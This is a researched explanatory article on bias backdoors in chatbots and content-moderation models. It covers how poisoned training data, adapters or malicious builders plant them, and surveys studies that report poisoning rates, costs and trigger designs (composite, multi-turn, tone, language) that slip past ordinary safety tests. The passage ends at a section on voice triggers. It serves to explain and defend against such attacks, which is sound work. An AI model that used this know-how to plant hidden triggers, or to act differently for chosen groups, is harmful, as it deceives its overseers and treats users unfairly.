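# Backdoors that make chatbots and content-moderation models produce biased output

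## What a backdoor is, and how chatbots and moderation models are trained

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The rule changes the model's behaviour only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a word, a topic, a language or, in systems that accept speech, a voice. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so the backdoor can go unnoticed for a long time.

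The target behaviour of some backdoors is biased output, which can take several forms. A chatbot may praise or disparage a company or politician regardless of the facts. It may state falsehoods about a chosen topic, or attach stereotypes and insults to a chosen group. It may refuse one group help that it gives to everyone else. A moderation classifier, which is a model that labels text or images as acceptable or not, may remove harmless posts by or about one group, or let through abuse aimed at that group. A single refusal or label may not look wrong, so the bias in these cases shows only when someone compares how the model treats the target group, the people the attacker means to disadvantage, with how it treats others.

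### Training a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network very large amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in answering requests. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical applications.

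Two kinds of further training turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with example answers. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people judge which of several answers to a request is better. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains the two common ways of using these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

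These later stages take much less computing than pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Türkoğlu reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for training on example answers and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of Olmo 3, a more recent family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 100 billion tokens of selected material on code, mathematics and general knowledge, followed by instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages before instruction tuning took about 47 days and the later ones about nine.

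Pretraining uses large amounts of low-quality web text, while later training uses small, high-quality datasets, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The small datasets have a large influence on how a chatbot answers, which makes them an attractive target for tampering.

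Commercial developers disclose less about their training data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The training data may also include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly allowed for training, so an attacker could conceivably poison it through conversations.

Many organisations fine-tune a finished model instead of going through these stages themselves. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. To save memory, they often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises the model while the original weights stay unchanged. Türkoğlu notes that one such method, QLoRA, made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. People share adapters online, and whoever installs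 one also installs any hidden rule its maker trained into it.

### Training a moderation classifier

A moderation classifier learns from labelled examples, each pairing a piece of content with a verdict. Google's toxicity scorer Perspective, a well-known early example, learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, according to Campus Technology's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017). Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day of service.

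Newer systems often use guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard model judges whether the user's request is unsafe and whether the chatbot's response is unsafe given that request. Many guard models are fine-tuned language models. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Meta made the first Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B, and that the developers of Aegis-Guard then adapted Llama Guard with low-rank adapters. A backdoor can therefore enter a guard model by the same routes as a chatbot, through the base model, the fine-tuning data or an adapter.

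People no longer write all the labels used to train moderation models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, part human-annotated and part synthetic. For unlabelled material, the Qwen team had several of its own language models propose labels and chose among them by vote, using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. The team also found that the mix of labels affects how tolerant the classifier is. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model began to pass some borderline texts that it had previously marked unsafe. This ordinary shift in threshold affects borderline texts in general, whereas a backdoor produces a similar change of verdict only in texts that contain the trigger.

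### The backdoor as a conditional rule

Write F for the model that clean training would have produced, and F′ for the backdoored one. For an input x:

- F′(x) = F(x), if x does not contain the trigger
- F′(x) = the target output, if x contains the trigger

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, state the rule in nearly this form, with a trigger sentence that the attacker adds to x. When the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't need to add anything, because any input about that topic already contains the trigger. For a chatbot, the "target output" is usually any answer that shows the target behaviour, such as a hostile answer about the chosen subject, rather than one fixed string. The first line holds only approximately in practice, because planting the rule may slightly reduce the model's accuracy.

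Attackers can install such a rule in several ways. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that the most studied is data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples the model learns from. If the attacker controls m of n training examples, the poisoning rate is m/n. The poisoned examples contain the trigger, and their labels or answers show the target behaviour. Training adjusts the model to fit all its examples, and the trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples from the rest, so the model can fit both sets by producing the target behaviour only when the trigger is present. In a classifier, the attacker may give the poisoned examples false labels, or keep the correct labels and alter only the content. Vassilev and colleagues note that the second method typically needs more poisoned examples but is the more realistic threat, because attackers often cannot control the labels.

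### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the backdoored model handles correctly.

In a hypothetical example, a forum uses a classifier to remove abusive comments, and an attacker has planted a backdoor that lets through any abusive comment that mentions a certain town. Testers who know the trigger collect 200 abusive comments that mention the town and 1,000 comments of all kinds that don't. They run both sets through the backdoored classifier and through a version without the backdoor.

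| Invented figures | Abusive comments with the trigger that the model passes | Comments without the trigger that the model labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier | 16 of 200 (8%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |
| Backdoored classifier | 190 of 200 (95%) | 920 of 1,000 (92.0%) |

The attack success rate is 95% and the clean accuracy is 92%. Each number is hard to interpret without the row above it. The clean classifier also misses some abuse, so 8 of the 95 percentage points would be there without a backdoor. Clean accuracy counts as high when it is close to the clean model's accuracy, even if that is not close to 100%.

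A successful backdoor scores high on both attack success rate and clean accuracy. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats the first as a measure of the backdoor's strength and the second as a measure of its stealth. Stealth matters because an owner would notice a model whose ordinary accuracy had collapsed, as Khilar (2026) explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's models, most with well under a billion parameters, answered simple factual questions, and the planted rule made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. A working backdoor of this kind had an attack success rate near 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%.

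An owner who does not know the trigger sees only results like those in the right-hand column of the table. Suppose the forum checks 10,000 comments from its normal traffic, of which two are abusive and mention the town. The backdoor can then add at most two errors, raising the error rate by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

Attack success is harder to measure for chatbots, because their answers have no fixed label to match. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the model gives a rude or aggressive reply or, for a backdoor that causes refusals, when it declines without a valid reason. It measures clean accuracy as the proportion of replies that correctly follow and address the instruction. Human grading is costly and often subjective, so another language model judges the replies, and the attack success rate depends partly on that model's judgments.

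### Four things that resemble a backdoor

Most bias in language models comes from ordinary data, and nobody planted it. Türkoğlu cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that the way people produce web text and developers collect and filter it favours views that are already dominant. Preference tuning adds the outlook of its raters, who for InstructGPT were about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers. Moderation has the same problem. Research listed on Perspective API's site found that a rater's identity makes a statistically significant difference to toxicity labels on identity-related comments.

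Developers test for this kind of slant. Anthropic gives its models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Without added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated the two sides even-handedly in 97.9% of cases. But such a test can reveal a backdoor only if the test requests happen to contain the trigger. When the trigger is a topic, a test may find the bias but not its cause. If a chatbot always disparages one politician, it may have learned to do so from its sources or from an attacker, and its answers alone may not show which.

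Attackers can also use poisoning to make a model worse overall, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. In one of their examples, attackers sent spam filled with words from legitimate mail, and filters that trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Standard performance figures usually reveal these attacks because the whole model degrades, but they are unreliable for detecting backdoors, which leave ordinary performance nearly intact.

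Prompt injection happens later, when the model is already in use. An attacker slips instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. The weights do not change, and a conversation without the planted text is unaffected. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack named Virtual Prompt Injection, which is a backdoor despite its name. The attacker tampers with the instruction-tuning data and does not have to inject anything when the model is in use.

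A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to get output that the developer has restricted, and it also leaves the model's weights unchanged. With a bias backdoor, the user is normally the person misled or treated unfairly rather than the attacker, and may unknowingly set off the trigger by asking an innocent question. A backdoor can also enable jailbreaks, since an attacker may plant a trigger that switches off a model's refusals.

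### From wrong labels to attitudes

Early work on backdoors concerned images. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues presented BadNets. Gu's team added a small patch to some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class the team had chosen.

Dai and Chen applied the idea to text in 2019. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes a text word by word, to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. To poison the training set of 10,000 reviews, they inserted a harmless-looking sentence into some negative reviews and relabelled these as positive. They then tested the model on 300 reviews containing the sentence, repeating each experiment five times. With 100 poisoned reviews, or 1% of the training set, the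 attack succeeded 82% to 95% of the time, depending on which of three sentences served as the trigger. Accuracy on untouched reviews was 84.0% to 84.4%, against 84.5% for a model trained without poisoned reviews. The attack succeeded 58% to 78% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and more than 96% of the time at rates of 2% and above.

This was a small network with two possible answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a present-day chatbot would behave. But the pattern has lasted. A small share of bad examples produces a high attack success rate and a loss of accuracy that could be mistaken for noise. By 2021 researchers had planted hidden backdoors in models for translation, question answering and the detection of toxic comments. These models were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

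In all the classifier attacks, the target behaviour was a wrong label, which anyone could check against the right one. Das and colleagues describe how this changed as language models went from sorting text to writing it. The target could now be a fixed sentence or a sentiment, such as a negative view of one politician, expressed in any wording. Earlier studies also mostly assumed that the attacker was an outsider who slipped a few examples into someone else's training data. Das and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to sway public opinion may build and distribute the model personally, and can then poison as much of the data as they like.

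## How poisoned examples reach a deployed system

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the model's training. The ways to do this range from leaving a comment on a public website to building the model. They differ in how much the attacker controls and in what the model's eventual owner can check.

### Public web text

Pretraining uses text that crawlers collect from the web, so anyone who publishes online may contribute to the training data. An attacker who publishes poisoned text controls its wording, but not which pages the crawler visits, how the developer filters them or how training proceeds. The developer has all the text, but there is far too much for people to read.

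Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left under a web page would reach a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through the tools that prepared the data for Olmo 3. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

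0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This share is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same dataset. The estimate depends on one developer's filters, and it may be too high because some sites have protections against automated posting that are not visible in an archived page.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments would change a model. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies. The bias applied to any comparison of the two companies, without a secret trigger. After pretraining, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data then cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias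 after the same tuning, compared with less than 15% for the largest.

Some pretraining backdoors last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one that survived all the later stages of clean training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. It made software agents take harmful actions and did not involve bias.

### Shared datasets and hired contributors

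Developers also train on datasets that other people publish. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. Anyone who gains control of a listed address can change what later users download without changing the list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images with captions, at about $60. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* that providers that fine-tune chatbots on unverified public text run a similar risk.

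Instruction-tuning data often comes from vendors, who hire contractors to write it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who recruits a few of these contractors and controls only the examples they write. The developer can read the examples, but most requests have many good answers, so a contractor can defend a slanted answer as a matter of style.

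In one experiment, 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the training set, made a model give biased replies 69.4% of the time on a chosen task. The biases studied included hidden advertising and slanted narratives. The attack used no trigger phrase, because the task, such as summarising product reviews, brought out the bias. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the first model's answers, a common technique called distillation. The smaller model gave biased replies 76.9% of the time. Its training data did not include the attacker's 25 examples, so its owner could not have found them by inspecting that data.

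An attacker can also poison preference data by acting as a rater, who chooses which of several answers counts as better. Honest raters also disagree with one another, so a few dishonest verdicts do not stand out to the developer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work showing that poisoned comparisons can plant backdoors both through a reward model and through direct preference optimisation.

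### Conversations reused for retraining

Some developers periodically fine-tune a chatbot on its recent conversations, which lets anyone with an account contribute training data. An attacker using this route controls only their own messages. The developer can store and search every conversation, but may have too many to check by hand.

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, simulated one such update on two chatbots that were small for the time. They made the first by fine-tuning BART, a 140-million-parameter language model, on about 13,000 everyday conversations. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

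Other chatbots simulated the users, since experiments on people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Each victim model took part in 24,000 conversations of ten turns. An automated malicious user sent abusive messages in some of these conversations, and the team varied their share, called the injection rate, from 1% to 40%. They then fine-tuned the victim to produce the users' messages, given the preceding turns. They did not train it to produce its own replies, because this would have reinforced its mistakes. Each abusive message from a user therefore became an example of how the chatbot should talk.

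The team tried two attacks. In the first, the malicious user was abusive throughout, aiming to make the chatbot abusive to everyone. In the second, a backdoor attack, the abuse followed messages containing a trigger word. In both, the abusive messages came from a chatbot that the team had trained to be toxic. The table gives the share of toxic replies after each attack.

| Injection rate | Attack without a trigger, ordinary inputs: BART chatbot | Attack without a trigger, ordinary inputs: BlenderBot | Backdoor attack, triggered inputs: BART chatbot | Backdoor attack, triggered inputs: BlenderBot |
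|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 74.8% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 88.8% | 2.4% |

Without an attack, at most 0.04% of replies to ordinary inputs were toxic. The classifier used to count toxic replies missed about a third of the toxic comments in its own test set, so the true rates after an attack were probably higher than measured. Toxic replies were much more common when the user's input was itself toxic. After the attack without a trigger at a 30% rate, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 60.5% of toxic inputs, and BlenderBot to 40.1%.

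The backdoor attack made the BART chatbot toxic mainly when the trigger appeared. At a 30% rate, it gave toxic replies to 89.6% of triggered inputs and 3.3% of the others. BlenderBot's apparent near-immunity in the table depended on how varied the abusive messages were. When the malicious user's messages shared more of their wording, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 70.6% of triggered inputs at a 10% rate and 99.5% at a 30% rate. However, repeated wording also makes the messages easier for a developer to find.

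Weeks and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier attack on text classifiers, which succeeded more than 99% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate. Several differences may explain why the chatbots were harder to poison. Someone who tampers with a classifier's dataset can write both the text and its label, whereas the malicious user wrote only one side of each conversation. A classifier also has few possible outputs, so all the poisoned examples can train it to produce the same one. A chatbot has to learn to be abusive in many wordings, which would explain why repetitive messages worked better. A single update also had to overcome what both chatbots had learned from mostly polite conversation. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's specially chosen training data gave it extra protection.

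A toxicity filter applied before retraining cut the backdoor attacks' success rate to below 1%, but attackers who disguised their messages regained some of the effect.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and the conversations were artificial. It is also unclear how closely the set-up matches what providers do today. Weeks and colleagues note that by 2023 OpenAI had said it used conversations to update ChatGPT, and Anthropic may also train on data from users who allow it. We can't tell from these disclosures whether the models are trained to imitate users' own words, as they were in the experiment. A provider could instead use conversations as a source of realistic questions, or learn only from users' ratings. An attacker would then have to poison the questions or the ratings, and we could infer little about the chances of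 success from the figures in the table.

### Downloaded models, federated training and malicious builders

Organisations that download a finished model or an adapter rely on whoever uploaded it. In 2023, Hugging Face, the best-known model-sharing site, hosted more than 2,100 chatbot models from users, according to Weeks and colleagues. A malicious uploader controls all the training that went into the file. The victim gets the weights and perhaps a description, but often not the training data. Das and colleagues assume that a cautious victim will at least run a standard benchmark, but a competent attacker will make sure the model passes it. Researchers have used poisoned adapters to make chatbots refuse requests.

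Federated training lets several organisations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own examples and sends the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls one participant can poison that participant's examples or tamper with the changes directly. The server's operator never sees the examples, so it can look for signs of a backdoor only in the submitted changes and the combined model. Some systems also encrypt each participant's changes for privacy, so the operator can inspect even less. Combining many contributions dilutes each one, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds can keep submitting changes that reinforce the backdoor.

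A malicious builder, such as a company or a government that wants to influence its chatbot's users, controls every stage of training. Das and colleagues assume this attacker in their experiments and expect it to fine-tune an existing model rather than pay for pretraining. The victims are the users, who see only the chatbot's answers if the builder offers it only as an online service. If the builder releases the weights, outsiders can also search those for a backdoor.

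### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier research on pretraining attacks usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

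This backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was then noticeably garbled. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had raised the score by more than 200 at every model size.

A similar pattern appears in fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model saw, and changed little when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

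The gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could make a chatbot biased. Gibberish is an unusually easy target because any nonsense counts as success, whatever the question. A biased chatbot has to write fluent answers that express the same attitude across many questions. It will also have learned from a lot of ordinary text about the subject of the bias, which works against the poison, whereas a rare trigger string may appear nowhere outside the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

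They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic instruction and preference tuning. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, instruction tuning alone removed most of the bias. The experiment's largest training set was also small by the standards of current chatbots, less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's. The same doubts apply to Graf and colleagues' estimate, based on the figure of 250 documents, that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million web pages. That may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, but nobody has established how many pages it would take to plant one that biases a chatbot.

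Planting bias takes fewer poisoned examples in the later stages of training. Chaudhari and colleagues needed only 25, though they targeted a single task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), about 100 were enough to make a model misjudge the sentiment of texts that contained a chosen phrase. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that even minimal poisoning could create political bias, and that larger models were more susceptible. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of their bias. The two results are compatible because the models in Graf's study went through clean instruction tuning after the poisoning, whereas poisoned fine-tuning data reaches a model near the end of its training.

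The number of poisoned examples can be misleading, because their effect also depends on the clean data around them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a harmless behaviour. Their poisoned examples contained a trigger and answered requests for the name of a bird with long-outdated names. Earlier work had found that such answers can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona in general conversation. After training on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its replies to unrelated questions containing the trigger. Adding 20,000 clean examples, which had no trigger and gave modern bird names, raised the figure to 71.9%. The persona remained rare without the trigger.

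Clarke and colleagues suggest that if every training example is about birds and contains the trigger, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answers. They think clean examples about birds rule out the topic, so the model learns to link the old-fashioned style to the trigger. The team did not study bias against groups, but the result matters for anyone who checks training data in separate batches, because a batch that has no visible effect when tested alone may still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest.

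### Tay and other public incidents

No one has publicly documented a deployed chatbot or moderation model with a bias backdoor. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because backdoors are hard to notice and outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model's training data. Three kinds of real incident resemble a bias backdoor.

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it a large amount of abuse, it began posting abuse itself, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it. Weeks and colleagues classify this as an attack without a trigger, like the first of their two experiments. Tay's behaviour deteriorated in public, whereas a backdoored chatbot would have stayed polite until someone used the trigger. Weeks and colleagues add that the incident yielded little technical information, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how the users'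 messages changed the system.

Biased answers can also come from an altered system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Such a change does not affect the model's weights, and the operator can undo it by restoring the old text. If a system prompt contains a rule about a single topic, users would see the same behaviour as with a backdoor, but the operator can find the rule by reading the prompt.

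Propaganda sites are the closest of the three to data poisoning. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes huge numbers of articles that attract few human readers, and some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for crawlers and chatbots. If they enter a training set, they could shift a model's answers on certain subjects, much as the planted comments did in Graf and colleagues' experiment. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim from such a site without having trained on it, and in that case blocking the site would stop it. To show that training was responsible, an investigator would have to turn off web search and compare the model with one trained without the suspect articles, which few people outside the company that made the model could do.

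## What sets a backdoor off: words, topics, languages and voices

The trigger determines who encounters a backdoor. A meaningless phrase produces biased output only when someone puts it into the input, whereas a trigger like the German language affects everyone who uses the chatbot in German. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) makes this point about hidden rules in the file that formats a conversation for the model. A trigger made of checkout vocabulary reaches people who use shopping assistants, and programmers' vocabulary reaches people who use coding assistants.

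Researchers often sort triggers by form. A token trigger consists of specific words or characters, while a semantic trigger depends on what the input is about, however it is worded. For biased output, who sets off the trigger matters more. Some triggers work only if someone who knows about them inserts them, while ordinary users set off others unknowingly.

### Triggers that somebody must insert

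Khilar's backdoor made models agree with users' wrong suggestions when a short trigger phrase came before the question. Nothing in the models' ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

Such a trigger is awkward for an attacker who wants to bias a chatbot. People who ask about a politician do not type a meaningless phrase first, so the attacker would need to control some other text that reaches the model, such as the instructions an app adds to each question. Inserted triggers suit attacks on moderation better, because the author of an abusive post can add the phrase to it.

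A rare trigger word stands out in the text, while a common one can set off the backdoor by accident. Attackers can avoid both problems by requiring several common words together. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one ordinary word in the model's instruction and another in the text it had to process. One of their tasks was to label tweets as hateful or normal, and the backdoor made the models choose "normal". With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time on all five models, and incomplete triggers almost never set it off.

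The backdoor responded less precisely to its trigger when less of the training data was poisoned. On a second task, naming the emotion in a message, the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 3%. Incomplete or misplaced triggers produced the target label in at most 2.1% of cases, about as often as in the unpoisoned model. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate was 28.1%, compared with 16.5% for the unpoisoned model, and incomplete triggers set off the backdoor in up to 16.7% of cases. In the larger LLaMA-30B, also at 1%, incomplete triggers set it off in up to 39.4% of cases. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model with few poisoned examples learns to react to either trigger word before it learns to require both.

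### Triggers spread over a conversation

A chatbot gives an attacker more places to put the parts of a trigger, because it reads the whole conversation before each reply. Write x for the user's messages and y for the chatbot's replies. In turn i, the input is

h<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>, y<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)

and the reply y<sub>i</sub> depends on all of it. A model that handles single requests reads only one x. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, point out that the attacker can place the parts in different messages and vary their order, and that each message then looks more natural than one containing the whole trigger.

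They tested this with pairs of topics. The chatbot was supposed to give a harmful answer about a criminal topic only if the other topic had already come up. In one setting both topics were criminal, and in the other the first was an everyday subject. The team then retrained the backdoored models on helpful and safe conversations, as a cautious buyer might. The table shows how often the full trigger produced a harmful answer in 100 test conversations per setting.

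| Model and topics | Clean model | Backdoored model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two criminal topics | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, everyday and criminal topic | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B, two criminal topics | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B, everyday and criminal topic | 3% | 93% | 71% |

When only one of the criminal topics came up, the backdoored Vicuna-7B still gave safe answers 96% of the time, slightly more often than the clean model. A safety test made up of single questions would therefore have missed the backdoor. Because the trigger was a combination of topics, a user could also set it off by chance. The experiment shows that a small chatbot can learn a backdoor that requires two topics, but not that it would then express a consistent prejudice. Hao and colleagues name gender bias as a target for future work.

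Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, studied a backdoor whose effect is closer to unequal service. It made Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B refuse harmless requests once two user messages had each contained part of the trigger. When the parts were rare words, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, regardless of which messages contained them. The models always refused with the same sentence, which is easier to learn than giving slanted answers worded differently each time.

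Long conversations are also slow to check. Tong and colleagues estimate that cleaning the training data with word-by-word filters would take about six times as long as the fine-tuning. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, put the trigger in the chatbot's own earlier reply, so checking only the user's messages cannot find it.

### Topics, tones and settings

The simplest trigger that users supply themselves is a topic, as in Virtual Prompt Injection. A topic trigger depends on the question rather than the person asking, but it often affects some groups more than others. For example, questions about a particular religion or illness come disproportionately from people who follow that religion or have that illness.

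Tone can also be a trigger. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data so that chatbots gave harmful answers to violent requests when the user sounded angry. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers in 85.6% of tests with angry remarks that had not appeared in training, compared with 51.2% for a version trained with one rare word as its trigger. The model had evidently learned to react to anger in general, not just to particular sentences. It also gave harmful answers to 28.1% of ordinary inputs, so it distinguished angry users from others only roughly.

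Dutta and colleagues write that an attacker could target demographic attributes in the same way, for instance in systems that make decisions about people, but they did not test this. Although anger is not a fixed trait, a backdoor that gave angry users worse help would do the most harm to people with a grievance.

*Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, a 2025 paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, used instructions about the form of the answer as triggers, such as a length limit, a number of paragraphs or an output language. With a length limit as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, GPT-3.5-turbo complied with harmful requests 94.3% of the time, Llama-3-8B 91.5% and Mistral-7B 95.8%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the models complied less than 4% of the time when the request set no length limit.

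A second version of the attack lowered the quality of answers instead. When the chosen condition was met, the models became much worse at step-by-step mathematics and somewhat worse at writing. He and colleagues note that users often ask for short answers to save money, since some providers charge by the token. A length trigger would therefore tend to give worse answers to people on tight budgets.

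### A language as the trigger

Huang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language could form part of a trigger, so that the backdoor would harm only people who used that language. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor in *BadLingual*. They assumed that the attacker publishes the model and so can choose its training data. The poisoned examples paired questions in the trigger language with answers that either stated that speakers of that language are less intelligent or were wrong.

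In the simpler version, the attacker knows what task the model will perform. Wang and colleagues tried German, French and Italian on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, poisoning 5% of the data. On two sets of common-sense questions, the models produced the insult in 89% to 99% of cases. On school science questions, the rate ranged from 26% for GLM-4-9B to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, both with Italian.

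False activations were close to zero in nearly all combinations and exceeded 1.8% in only one, where a DeepSeek model with a German trigger also reacted to 40.5% of clean questions from one of the common-sense sets. Wang and colleagues measured performance on clean inputs in English, so the results do not show whether a backdoor for Italian would also affect speakers of a closely related language such as Spanish.

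The backdoor was much less reliable when it was designed to work on any task, as it would need to in a chatbot. Its average success rate over six sets of questions ranged from 16% for Qwen-2.5-7B with German to 89% for a DeepSeek chatbot with French. At 16%, about one in six questions in German would draw an insult. The team's more elaborate training method beat a simple one in seven of nine combinations of model and language, and did worse in the other two.

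A fixed insult would alarm its victims at once, but wrong answers are harder to recognise. In the simpler version, backdoors that give wrong answers also succeeded more than 85% of the time in most combinations. Language is an imperfect marker of a group, since a backdoor triggered by German misses Germans who write in English and affects students practising German. A dialect could also serve as a trigger and might mark a social group more closely.

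Translating every question into English before it reaches the model would remove the trigger. Wang and colleagues advise against this as a general practice, because translation introduces errors and keeps the model from using what it learned about a particular language and culture.

### A voice as the trigger

Many voice assistants convert speech to text with a speech-recognition model and then pass the text to a language model. Others use a single model that processes the sound directly. Earlier audio backdoors used triggers such as birdsong, inaudible tones or an emotional way of speaking, and most required the attacker to play or alter a sound while the system was in use. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) removed that need by making one person's natural voice the trigger.

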